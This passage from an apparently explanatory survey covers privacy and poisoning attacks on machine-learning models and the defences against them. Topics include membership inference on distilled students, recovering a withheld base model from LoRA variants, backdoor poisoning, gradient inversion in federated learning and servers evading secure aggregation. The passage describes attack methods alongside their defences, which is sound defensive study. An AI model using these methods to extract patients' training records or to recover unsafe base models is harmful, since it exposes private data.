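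Giving negative gaps a weight of about 4% corrects for chance. A model that has not trained on the record will still sometimes beat all eight reference models, and wide margins are more common where the models disagree strongly. Under a simple statistical model, the weighted negative gaps cancel out these chance wins on average.

Lu and colleagues attacked five students in each of three subjects:

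| | Mathematics | Medical questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, token probabilities visible | 0.83–0.93 | 0.83–0.97 | 0.84–0.90 |
| Members found at a 1% false-positive rate | 21–58% | 35–74% | 27–58% |
| AUC, text only | 0.73–0.81 | 0.69–0.85 | 0.66–0.79 |
| Members found at a 1% false-positive rate, text only | 15–31% | 19–39% | 8–41% |

When probabilities were visible, the new attack had a mean AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best older attack on each student. When the older attacks also used the student's new responses instead of the reference answers, the best of them averaged 0.826, so most of the improvement came from using those responses. Hiding probabilities weakened the new attack and made it slower, since the text-only version needs about 4,000 to 8,000 queries per record.

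The attacker has to know a lot, including the student's starting model, the teacher and the training settings. The attack also depends on having similar data. When the researchers trained the mathematics reference models on a different collection of problems, the AUC fell to between 0.72 and 0.88. The students were also fairly easy targets because training used each record about four to eight times, judging by the batch sizes and numbers of steps.

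A second test measures whether distillation moved the student towards the teacher on a particular prompt. *Policy Alignment* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) combines this measure with other signals and reports AUCs of 0.791 to 0.941 on mathematics problems. The test suits an auditor better than an outsider, because it needs the student from both before and after distillation and a set of prompts already known to be members or non-members. It performed close to chance when the prompts were so alike that training on one also moved the student towards the teacher on the others.

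Lu and colleagues tried two defences on their smallest Qwen student. One was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. The other combined LoRA with differentially private training at ε ≈ 8. The table gives the attack's AUC, followed by the percentage points that distillation added to the student's test score:

| Training | Mathematics | Medical questions | Programming |
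|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 0.916, +5.0 | 0.967, +4.0 | 0.847, +0.6 |
| LoRA | 0.646, +2.5 | 0.787, +2.5 | 0.659, +0.1 |
| LoRA with noise | 0.490, +1.7 | 0.504, +0.0 | 0.510, +0.1 |

The noise stopped the attack, but on medical questions it also removed nearly all the benefit of distillation. The mathematics gains are uncertain because the test has only 30 questions. With eight tries at each, a gain of 1.7 points is four more correct answers out of 240. A guarantee of ε ≈ 8 is weak on its own, so the evidence for protection again depends on the attack tested.

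### Fine-tuned variants can reveal a withheld base model

LoRA creates a different risk for an owner who publishes several variants of a model but withholds the base model. The base may be the owner's most valuable asset, or it may lack the safety training that the variants received.

The parameters of one layer form a large table of numbers, W. LoRA adds a second table, M, so the variant has W + M. M is the same size as W but has a much simpler structure, because it is the product of two narrow tables. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 17 million numbers, but when the narrow tables are 16 wide, about 131,000 numbers determine M. Their width limits the "rank" of M, so the change is called low-rank. Developers often publish only the sum, and they assumed that nobody could then separate W from M.

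*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that several variants of the same base can reveal the base's weights W almost exactly. One variant isn't enough, because many different pairs of a base and a low-rank change add up to the same weights. Each further variant rules out some candidate bases, since the true base must differ from every variant by a low-rank change.

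Five variants were enough to recover the original image classifier and the original Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose variants came from a public website. The attack on the language model Mistral-7B used 8 or 12 variants, depending on the type of fine-tuning. On a scale where 0 means identical images, the recovered Stable Diffusion model's images differed from the original's by 0.009, compared with 0.514 for a single variant and 0.482 for a plain average of the variants. The attack needs no training data and sends no queries, so query limits and output filters can't stop it.

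An owner who releases many variants should therefore assume that the base may become public too. Judging each release separately misses this risk, because a fifth variant may make the base recoverable when the first four did not. Variants that customers publish also count. If the hospital fine-tuned a language model to stop it from repeating old discharge letters, someone who recovered the base could have a model that still repeats them.

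The method requires the parameters of several low-rank variants, so it doesn't work on variants that users can only query. The owner can also give the base its safety training first and make every variant from the result, so that the variants can reveal only that safer model. Horwitz and colleagues left open whether the method could extend to models whose parameters have all been fine-tuned.

Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence in 2024, but *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for models that run on phones. It removes the most important components of the base model's parameters and keeps part of the information needed to restore them as keys in protected hardware. Even with many variants, the parameters recovered by the attack were far from the originals. But fine-tuning the damaged model on 100,000 examples raised its score for matching images to descriptions from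 0.118 to 0.231, not far below the original's 0.267. The defence also depends on the keys staying secret, so it can't protect ordinary variants that anyone may download and run.

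## Can several models protect data instead?

The hospital's three models reveal more together than separately because all three were trained on the same X-rays. If the hospital instead splits its patients into three groups and trains one model on each, a patient's X-rays can affect only one model, and the other two give an attacker no evidence about her. If each model has a guarantee of ε = 1, her total privacy loss is still at most 1, because losses add up only across models that used her data.

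Splitting the data is not enough by itself, because the model trained on her X-rays has fewer other images to hide their effect. An attacker who can query that model directly may learn more than from a model trained on everything. The defences below therefore keep the separate models private and release only a combined answer, or a new model trained on such answers. Rezaei and colleagues found that averaging models trained on the same data usually makes membership inference easier. They report that training the models on separate parts of the data weakens the attack but also makes the ensemble less accurate.

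### Teachers that vote

PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles) turns this idea into a formal guarantee. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, introduced it. A hospital would use it like this:

1. Split the private X-rays into 250 separate parts and train one teacher model on each, without adding noise.
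2. Show all the teachers the same public, unlabelled X-ray and count their votes for each diagnosis.
3. Add random noise to each count and report only the diagnosis with the highest noisy count.
4. Repeat this for a fixed number of public X-rays, then train a student model on them with the noisy winners as labels.
5. Publish the student, and keep the teachers and the exact counts private.

The student learns about the private X-rays only through the winners of the noisy votes, so people can query it as often as they like, or even read its parameters, without further loss of privacy.

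Suppose 180 teachers vote "pneumonia" and 70 vote "healthy". Each private X-ray is in only one teacher's training data. Removing it could change that teacher completely, but the teacher still has only one vote. At worst the result becomes 179 to 71, so each count changes by at most one.

The noise hides this change. In their experiments, Papernot and colleagues used Laplace noise, which adds or subtracts a random amount that averages 20 votes in size. If the gap between two diagnoses is g votes and the noise has scale b = 20, the chance that noise reverses the result is

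(2 + g/b) / (4e^(g/b)).

For a gap of 110 votes, this is about 0.8%. A close vote gives a very different result:

| Vote | Chance that the answer is "pneumonia" | The same chance if one teacher switches to "healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| 180 to 70 | 99.23% | 99.16% |
| 126 to 124 | 52.5% | 50.0% |

When the vote is clear, the answer is almost certain to be "pneumonia" with or without the X-ray, so it reveals very little about that X-ray. If the vote is close, though, one teacher can noticeably change the odds, and without noise a single X-ray could decide the answer.

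Each answer adds at most ε = 0.1 to the privacy loss at this noise level, whatever the vote, so basic composition gives a total of 10 for 100 answers. Papernot and colleagues took into account how clear each vote was and calculated a total of ε = 2.04 for 100 answers about MNIST digits, compared with 5.80 under a general rule that doesn't use the votes. But the lower figure depends on the private data, so publishing it exactly could also leak information. An owner would have to add noise to it first, and the reported figures don't include that noise.

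Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, withheld the teachers' answer when too few teachers agreed. This reduces the privacy loss from close votes, and the student loses little because those answers are often wrong. The agreement check uses noisy vote counts, since withholding an answer also reveals something about the votes. They also switched to Gaussian noise, which produces very large errors less often.

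| Data | Year | Teachers | Answers used | ε | Student's accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 2016 | 250 | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | 2018 | 250 | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2016 | 250 | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | 2018 | 250 | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Glyph (150 printed symbols) | 2018 | 5,000 | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |

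The students did well partly because they also learned from unlabeled public images. In these tests, the "public" images came from the same collection as the private ones. The public X-rays available to a hospital may come from different scanners and kinds of patients than its private ones, which would probably make the student less accurate.

PATE also needs a lot of data. The Glyph teachers were trained on separate portions of about 65 million images, or about 13,000 each. If the hospital divides its 10,000 X-rays among 250 teachers, each gets 40.

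### Using the same vote against poisoning

A vote among separately trained models also limits what a poisoner can do. Suppose the hospital answers queries with the majority vote of its 250 models, without noise, and the vote on an X-ray is 180 to 70 for pneumonia. Each corrupted model can move one vote from "pneumonia" to "healthy", which reduces the gap of 110 by two. If 54 models switch, pneumonia still wins by 126 to 124. If 55 switch, the vote is tied and the result depends on the tie-breaking rule.

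*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) turns this count into a certificate for each answer. The certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same if an attacker adds or removes any 54 or fewer training records, but not that the answer is correct. Altering a record counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the new version may belong to a different part. The certificate therefore covers only up to 27 altered records.

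The guarantee holds only if one record can't affect how the owner assigns the others. If the hospital sorted its X-rays into a list and cut the list into 250 equal pieces, one extra image near the start could push other images into different pieces. Levine and Feizi instead assign each image by a number calculated from its own pixels. They also fix the random choices in training, so a model changes only when its training data change.

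This table gives their accuracy on unpoisoned data and the number of added or removed records at which half of all test images still had a correct, certified answer:

| Data | Parts | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs (39,209 images) | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
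| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Splitting the data into more parts allows a larger certificate in principle, but each model then has less data and the votes become closer. On MNIST, models trained on about 20 digit images each were right only half the time, yet their majority vote was right 93% of the time. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 parts made both the accuracy and the certificate worse.

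The bounds are much better if the attacker can only change labels. Every model can then learn general features from all the images, and the owner has to split only the labels. With 1,000 parts, this method was 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels.

These certificates assume that a single bad record is enough to control a model's vote, which is usually too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many labels an attacker must change to flip each model's vote, then find the fewest changes that would reverse the overall result. In the hospital example, if every "pneumonia" vote takes three changed labels to flip, forcing a tie takes 165 changes instead of 55.

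On CIFAR-10, the median certified robustness was 219 changed labels with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data did better than the same kind of model trained on parts, so splitting may sometimes reduce robustness. These results cover only changed labels and mainly describe infinitely wide networks, which very wide real networks approximate. The comparison of 10 parts with 1,000 also used settings that strongly discourage the models from fitting individual labels. More parts could help if the settings discouraged this less.

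*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the certificates to records linked to one another by assigning each link or label to exactly one part.

Evidence about attacks that exceed the certified limit comes from experiments. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) planted a backdoor triggered by a black square in a version of ImageNet with 1.28 million small photographs. With 32 poisoned images, the backdoor worked 70% of the time on a single model and 23% of the time on an ensemble with 16 parts, which can certify at most eight changes. With 3,843 poisoned images, it worked more than 99% of the time on both. A one-pixel trigger was harder to learn. Even with 3,843 poisoned images, it worked only 2% of the time on the ensemble, compared with 81% on the single model.

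*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that partition defences are within a constant factor of the best possible, provided their models learn from as little data as possible. If this is right, better certificates against general poisoning will have to come mostly from models that need less data.

### Answering without the models that trained on a record

An owner can also use several models to hide whether a record was in the training data. When someone queries a training record, the owner answers using only models that were not trained on it. Those models respond to it as they would to any new record, so their answers should not reveal that it was used in training.

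*MIAShield* (2022) splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and excludes the model that trained on the queried record. It can identify that model by looking for the record in the training data or by assuming that the most confident model trained on it. *Dual-Model Defense* (2024) applies the idea to image generators, with two models that each train on half the data. The owner can use the pair to generate images or distil it into a student model.

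*Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* (Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) describes SELENA, a defence that lets the parts overlap so that each model gets more data. It trains 25 models and leaves each record out of the training data for ten of them. If a query exactly matches a training record, the owner answers with the ten models trained without that record. For any other query, the owner picks a training record at random and answers with the ten models trained without it.

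Tang and colleagues prove that an attacker who queries a record once, unchanged, can do no better than guess whether it was used in training. But if he changes a single pixel, the system no longer matches the query to the training record, and on average six of the ten models that answer will have trained on the original. He can also identify training records by repeating a query, because the answer stays the same for a training record but varies for a new one.

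SELENA therefore adds a distillation step. The owner asks the ensemble about each training record once, trains a new model on the answers, and releases only that model. The table shows its accuracy and the success of the best attack tried, where guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, SELENA | Best attack, ordinary model | Best attack, SELENA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
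| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 77.0% | 74.6% | 74.8% | 58.3% |
| Purchase100 (shopping records) | 83.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% | 54.3% |
| Texas100 (hospital records) | 52.3% | 52.6% | 66.0% | 55.1% |

SELENA also did well on a stricter test in *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (2024), lowering the share of members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate from 12.46% to 1.72%. In the same paper, the protection failed when the owner ran training code that an attacker had altered to make the model memorise more.

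*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) shows that such averages can be far lower than the risk to individual examples. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 model identified about 4% of members overall but identified the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time.

They then retested SELENA and four other defences, using attacks adapted to each defence and aimed at especially vulnerable records. Earlier evaluations had understated the leakage by about a factor of ten. All five defences leaked more than a model of similar accuracy trained with clipped gradients and a little noise. The noise was too small to give a meaningful formal guarantee, but an owner who wants practical protection without losing much accuracy should probably try this method before resorting to training 25 models.

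### The costs of splitting

Each model in a partition defence has less data to learn from, which reduces accuracy most when the task is hard. On the small ImageNet photographs, which have 1,000 classes, Wang and Feizi measured an accuracy of 52.5% with one model, 35.9% with the data split into three parts, and 18.3% with 16 parts.

Training several models can take no longer than training one if the data is split into separate parts, because only one model trains on each record. With narrower networks for the smaller parts, Wang and Feizi cut the total training time from 5.3 hours for one model to 2.9 hours for 16. But every query then had to go through all 16, so answering 50,000 queries took 119 seconds instead of 15. A distilled student avoids this delay because it answers queries alone. SELENA uses such a student, but its training is slow because its parts overlap. On CIFAR-100, training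 took 29.6 hours on one processor, compared with 1.8 hours for an ordinary model.

Near-duplicates are harder to deal with because all these defences rely on knowing which models a record can affect. Suppose a patient has ten similar X-rays and the hospital puts them in ten different parts of the training data. Removing them all could change ten votes, taking the result from 180–70 to 170–80. PATE's guarantee still holds for each X-ray but is weaker for the patient. A poisoner can likewise add slightly different copies of one image, and each counts separately towards the certified limit.

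In SELENA, the answer for one X-ray may come from models that trained on its near-copy, so the final model can still pick up traces of the copy. Aerni and colleagues found that SELENA protects near-duplicates worst. The hospital can keep all of a patient's known images in the same part, or leave them all out of the same models. It can't do this for copies it doesn't recognise, such as an image that another clinic has cropped and filed under a new patient number.

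## What can the coordinating server learn while several owners train one model?

When five hospitals train a joint pneumonia model by federated learning, each keeps its X-rays on its own machines but sends updates to a coordinating server. The server therefore has much more information than an outsider who queries the finished model. It has the parameters each hospital started from and, without further protection, the changes that hospital's images made to them.

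### One round of training

In each round, the server sends out the current parameters and averages the updates it gets back, often giving more weight to hospitals with more data.

In the simplest version, FedSGD, a hospital sends one gradient calculated on one batch of images. In federated averaging (FedAvg), it takes several training steps locally and sends the total change to the model's weights.

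An honest-but-curious server follows this procedure but tries to work out the hospitals' data from their updates. A malicious server also tampers with the parameters it sends out. The other hospitals can learn something from the joint model too, but they normally don't see one another's separate updates.

### Why an update can contain a record

Suppose a neuron in a model's first layer calculates z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b from a record (x₁, x₂). Let δ be the rate at which the loss changes with z. A change in w₁ changes z by x₁ times as much, so the gradient for w₁ is δx₁. The gradient for w₂ is likewise δx₂, and the gradient for b is δ.

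If a hospital trained on one record and sent weight gradients of (0.2, 0.5) and a bias gradient of 0.1, the server can divide the first by the second:

(0.2, 0.5) / 0.1 = (2, 5).

That is the exact record. The server doesn't need similar data or imitation models, and the same division works for a record with thousands of attributes. It fails only if δ is zero, for example because the neuron was inactive on that record.

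With a batch of records, the division returns a mixture. Suppose the batch also contains the record (4, 1), with a bias gradient of 0.3 and therefore weight gradients of (1.2, 0.3). The weight gradients then sum to (1.4, 0.8) and the bias gradients to 0.4, so the division gives (3.5, 2), which matches neither record. But many neurons activate only for some inputs. If only one record in the batch activates a neuron, dividing that neuron's gradients still recovers that record exactly.

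*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that recover batches of up to 200 records from fully connected networks without tampering by the server. These attacks require the batch to have fewer records than each record has attributes. Images usually meet this condition because they have thousands of pixels, but a table with 20 columns usually doesn't.

The division is less useful in deeper networks because it recovers the input to a layer, and only the first layer's input is the record itself. Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights to every patch of a picture, so each gradient mixes contributions from all the patches. Taking several local training steps also complicates recovery, because the parameters change after every step and the server receives only the total change.

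### Searching for an image that gives the same update

When division doesn't work, the server can search for data that would have produced the update, a method called optimisation-based gradient inversion. The server first works out the image's label, which is usually easy if the batch doesn't contain several images of the same class. It then starts with random noise, calculates the gradient the model would produce from it, and adjusts the pixels to bring this gradient closer to the one the hospital sent. It repeats this thousands of times.

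A common version looks for the image x that minimises

1 − cos(g(x), g*) + λ · TV(x).

Here g* is the hospital's gradient and g(x) is the gradient from the guessed image. Their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. TV measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, and a larger λ pushes the search towards smoother images. For text, the search adjusts the lists of numbers that represent tokens and then replaces each list with the closest real token, as *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) describes.

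*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds that the search reconstructs images less accurately with larger batches, higher resolution, several images of the same class and several local steps. The paper also proves an upper limit on the reconstruction error. One part of that limit grows with the square root of the batch size, so it is four times as large for 16 images as for one. The proof assumes that the search problem has a single, well-shaped minimum, which is rarely true for neural networks, so it is more useful for explaining the trend than for predicting the error.

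The search also works less well on a trained model, because different images then produce more similar gradients. Early rounds of training may therefore expose more than later ones.

### How well does this work on realistic image models?

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens et al., 2025) tested attacks by an honest-but-curious server on modern image models. The test conditions made the attack easy, because nearly every update came from a single image and a single training step, and the server knew the correct label.

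Even so, only one of five standard ImageNet classifiers, Swin-T, revealed recognisable structure at the usual resolution of 224 × 224 pixels. Two others revealed faint traces of colour, and two produced little but noise. Adding a second image to Swin-T's batch turned its reconstruction almost entirely to noise too. Three models that detect objects in photographs revealed nothing recognisable under normal training.

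Small design choices made a large difference to how much a network leaked. Many networks rescale their internal values to a standard mean and spread, a step called normalisation. In a test with batches of 16 CIFAR-10 pictures, a ResNet18 that normalised values before each convolution leaked recognisable images, while one that normalised them afterwards did not. The second network became vulnerable when clients used fixed normalisation values instead of calculating them from the current images. Swin-T and its successor SwinV2-T also leaked enough to reconstruct images accurately after the researchers adapted them to 32 × 32 pictures.

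An attack may fail only because the attacker searched badly, so Valadi and colleagues strengthened the attack first. Clients often send running averages of their normalisation values, in which the newest batch typically counts for 10%. If a running mean rises from 0.50 to 0.53, the server can calculate that the newest batch's mean was 10 × 0.53 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.80. Matching these exact batch values gave better reconstructions than matching the running averages, which is what earlier attacks did.

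They also tested whether the gradient could guide the search towards the true image. Starting from noise, they moved step by step towards the true image and compared each step with ten random steps of the same length. For the object detectors under normal training, at least one random step improved the gradient match more than the step towards the true image in 88% to 97% of the comparisons. A better search method would probably not help much there, because the gradient gives little indication of which direction leads to the true image. For two classifiers, the search failed differently. Steps towards the true image did improve the match, but the final picture was only as good as the starting guess, which suggests that many different images fit the same gradient.

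These results are reassuring for large, modern image models, but less so for the hospitals. Valadi and colleagues warn that medical imaging often uses small networks, low resolution and the kind of normalisation they found vulnerable. They tested one target image per setting, judged success partly by eye, and excluded the considerably stronger attacks that can be built using knowledge of typical images.

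The uncertainty has affected a real project. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the parameters they exchanged might contain sensitive information that an inversion attack could expose, and the providers did not extend the project. Their models used tables of patient data, so results on photographs don't show whether the authority was right.

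### A server that designs the model to separate records

Diana and colleagues tested tabular data, but with a malicious server. The server chooses parameters that keep the records apart, rather than trying to untangle a mixture of them.

Suppose each record contains a patient's age and number of previous hospital stays. The server sends out a model in which neuron A activates for patients over 60 and neuron B for patients over 40. Everyone who activates A also activates B, so subtracting A's gradients from B's leaves only the contribution of patients aged 41 to 60. Suppose there is only one such patient, and the difference is (5.1, 0.4) for the weights and 0.1 for the bias. Dividing the weight values by the bias value gives (51, 4), so the server learns that she is 51 and has had four previous hospital stays.

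The subtraction works because the server also sets the later layers in a way that tells it how strongly each neuron affects the output, so it can correct for differences between neurons. In the actual attack, the thresholds apply to a random combination of all the attributes, and a layer of 1,000 neurons tests many thresholds at once.

The server still has to find out whether a range contains one record or several. In the next round, it divides the range into smaller ones and changes the later layers at random, which changes the proportions in which any remaining records mix. If the old mixture is still a combination of the new ones, each smaller range almost certainly contains at most one record. The server then knows its reconstructions are correct. This check matters for tables because a false row of numbers may look like a real patient's record, whereas a person can often recognise a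 badly reconstructed photograph.

Diana and colleagues recovered all 2,048 records in a client's sample of US census data in 11 rounds, with no false ones. An older attack took 20 rounds, even when it was given how close together the records were. After four rounds it had nearly 1,000 correct records mixed with about 430 false ones, and no way to tell them apart.

The two studies used very different conditions:

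| | Image study | Census study |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Honest but curious | Malicious |
| Models | Standard image classifiers and detectors | Fully connected network with three layers |
| Records per update | Usually 1 | 2,048 |
| Local training | One step | One step |
| Result | Little recognisable, with some exceptions | Every record recovered exactly |

Whether the data are photographs or tables probably matters less than what the server can do. Diana and colleagues report that their group's earlier malicious attack recovered up to 1,024 ImageNet images from one batch in ten rounds. *ARES* (2026) recovered images from batches of 32 without visible loss, provided each image fell into a separate bin.

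Guo and colleagues consider malicious attacks impractical because clients can detect changes to the model. Diana and colleagues assume that clients use the parameters they receive without checking them. In their attack, the server adds no layers and can give the later layers realistic-looking weights, but it gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights. A hospital that inspected the model could notice the identical weights, but perhaps nobody will inspect it if the hospitals run the server's software automatically.

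### Recovering text

A language model's vocabulary is finite, so an honest-but-curious server can test every token in it. This gives the server an advantage that it doesn't have with image models.

The model represents every token as a list of numbers called an embedding. In the first attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, each column of the gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs from the batch's tokens. Suppose a batch contains only "fever", with the embedding (1, 0, 0), and "cough", with (0, 1, 0). The third number in every column is then zero, as in (0.2, 0.5, 0), so the server can rule out "fracture", whose embedding is (0, 0, 1).

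The DAGER attack uses this test to recover whole batches of text exactly. The test fails when a batch contains so many tokens that weighted sums of their embeddings can produce any list of numbers of the same length. Real embeddings are much longer than three numbers, so this takes many tokens, but long documents and large batches can contain enough.

*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) extends the attack to larger batches. The new attack first collects likely tokens, then builds candidate sentences from them, and then chooses the few sentences whose gradients best add up to the client's update. In one example, DAGER output the same film review twice, while the new attack recovered the two different reviews in the batch. On models with up to 8 billion parameters, it recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128.

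Adding a little noise can also defeat DAGER, because no embedding then passes its test exactly. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for the embeddings that come closest to passing. On Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3-4B, with noise of standard deviation up to 0.001, it recovered more than 70% of the text, measured by word overlap, while DAGER recovered almost nothing. A defence can therefore stop an older attack and still leave the text exposed. The result doesn't show that strong differential privacy fails, because the guarantee also depends on how large the noise is relative to the clipping limit.

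These attacks all need the server's view of the updates, as *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) points out.

### Adding noise without stopping training

Clients can add noise to their updates before sending them, but this makes training less precise. Ren and Zhang (2026) explain in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* that the problem gets worse towards the end of training. Gradients shrink as the model improves, so noise of a fixed size eventually overwhelms them.

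One proposed defence adds noise only at right angles to the gradient and in proportion to the gradient's length. For example, adding the noise vector (−8, 6) to the gradient (3, 4) gives an update of (−5, 10). This update looks very different, but with a small learning rate it reduces the loss by about as much as the original gradient would. In tests that included chest X-rays, the method balanced accuracy and protection against inversion better than existing defences. The proof of protection relies on assumptions about the gradients, so it doesn't replace the guarantee of differential privacy.

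### Hiding the separate updates

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any of them separately. Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 3, 5 and 7. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client in the pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it:

| Client | Update | Mask shared by A and B | Mask shared by A and C | Mask shared by B and C | Sent to the server |
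|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +10 | +4 | | 17 |
| B | 5 | −10 | | +6 | 1 |
| C | 7 | | −4 | −6 | −3 |
| Sum | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The server receives 17, 1 and −3, which add up to 15. It can't work out A's update from the 17 because it doesn't know the masks. A real update contains a separate masked value for every parameter, and clients generate all the masks from a short shared secret.

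If C loses its connection after the clients agree on the masks, the other two messages add up to 18 instead of 8, because the masks shared with C don't cancel. Practical protocols give each client pieces of the others' secrets, so that enough clients together can remove the leftover masks. In *DisAgg* (2026), a newer protocol, each client splits its update into encrypted shares for a few randomly chosen clients. Those clients add up the shares they receive and send the server only partial sums.

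A sum of clients' updates is harder to invert than a single update, and even if the server recovers a record, the sum doesn't show whose it is. In *Gradient Disaggregation*, Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021) measured how reconstruction quality falls as more updates are summed, using a simple image network with one picture per client. The PSNR, a measure of similarity to the original image where higher is better, was 36.5 dB for one client's update, 18.8 for the sum of two, 13.9 for four and 6.1 for 32.

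With only five hospitals, each hospital's update is hidden among just four others. If the server secretly controls some of the hospitals, it can subtract their updates from the sum. In the example above, a server that controls B and C knows the 5 and the 7, so it can calculate A's 3 from the total. Gilbert (2022), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, warns that a malicious server could invent as many fake clients as it needs to do this. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) uses signed messages and cryptographic proofs to limit later cheating by the server, but assumes that the setup phase, when clients register their keys, is honest. The hospitals would therefore need an independent way to check who owns each key.

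### Sending different models to different clients

The server can also get around secure aggregation without breaking the cryptography, because it chooses the model parameters that it sends to each client. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows that the server can send the normal model to client A and a sabotaged one to clients B and C. The sabotaged model contains a layer whose neurons never activate, so B's and C's training data produce a gradient of zero. If A's update is 3, the three updates are 3, 0 and 0, and secure aggregation correctly returns their sum, which equals A's update.

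The attack works however many clients take part, but B and C can easily notice that their gradients are zero. Pasquini and colleagues therefore developed a version that is much harder to detect. It uses only two of the network's parameters to determine whether a particular image is in A's batch, and the rest of each update looks normal. The server trains A's copy of the model so that these two parameters have a non-zero gradient only if the batch contains that image. In everyone else's copy, the gradient of these parameters is always zero.

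On three sets of small photographs, this version was right about 99% of the time for batches of up to 128 images, and at least 96% of the time for the largest batches. Its mistakes were false alarms, usually caused by similar images.

Clients can defend themselves in several ways:

- **Refusing to send a zero update.** This stops the simple attack but not the one that uses two parameters.
- **Comparing models.** Each client signs a short fingerprint of the model it received and shares it with the others. If the fingerprints differ, the clients stop. This can require an extra round of messages.
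- **Making the masks depend on the model.** Each pair generates its mask from both its shared secret and the parameters it received. If A has a different model from B and C, A might add 10 while B subtracts 25, and the server gets a meaningless total. This needs no extra messages.

Comparing models and tying the masks to the models both require clients to know one another's genuine keys. Neither method works in systems that deliberately combine updates to different versions of a model so that slow clients don't hold up the rest.

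Neither method stops a server that sends every hospital the same malicious model. The sum of FedSGD updates is the gradient of one larger batch, so the thresholds that separate records within one hospital could in principle separate them across all five. The server would recover patients' records without learning which hospital they came from, though the records themselves might reveal that. The hospitals would still have to inspect the model or add noise themselves, because a malicious server can omit any noise it is trusted to add.

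### Using participation records to separate the sums

A server can also compare sums from different rounds. Suppose each client sends the same update whenever it takes part, and the server receives three sums:

A + B = 8, B + C = 12, A + C = 10.

The sums total 30 and include each client's update twice, so A + B + C = 15. Subtracting B + C, which is 12, leaves A's update, 3.

Lam and colleagues showed that this can work even if the server doesn't know who took part in each round. Operators of federated learning often collect statistics, such as how many times each phone has trained, to avoid draining users' batteries. For example, the server might know that a phone took part three times in rounds 1 to 5 and twice in rounds 6 to 10. It looks for participation patterns that fit both these counts and the sums. Each sum contains values for thousands or millions of parameters, all with the same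 participants, so the server has plenty of evidence to find the right pattern.

In simulations, the attack correctly recovered the participation of up to 1,024 clients, with about 10% taking part in each round and a count every ten rounds. The calculation took minutes on a 64-core computer.

A client's updates normally vary between rounds, so the researchers kept the joint model fixed in their main experiments and treated the remaining variation as noise. With 100 clients using FedAvg, 200 rounds were usually enough to recover exactly which rounds every client had joined. But in one test where clients trained on a different 90% of their data each time, the researchers recovered the full pattern for only 6% of clients.

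Pasquini and colleagues object that phones in very large systems often take part only once, which leaves the server no rounds to compare. If five hospitals train a model together and all take part in every round, every sum includes the same hospitals, so the server can't separate their updates by comparing sums. But if one hospital misses a round while the model hardly changes, the difference between that round's sum and a full round's sum may roughly reveal its update.

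To prevent the attack, operators can stop collecting participation counts, collect fewer of them, or publish them with differential privacy. Clients can also add noise to their updates. Lam and colleagues warn that collecting fewer statistics makes it harder to find faults, and adding noise can make the model worse.

### Owners who hold different attributes of the same people

So far, every owner has had the same kinds of data about different people. But a hospital might have a patient's X-rays while a pharmacy has her prescriptions. They can train a joint model without merging these records by using split learning, which divides a neural network between its participants. Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, describe the basic method:

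1. Each owner runs its part of a patient's data through its own first layers.
2. It sends the results, called activations, to the server.
3. The server combines the activations, runs them through the remaining layers and compares the prediction with the correct label.
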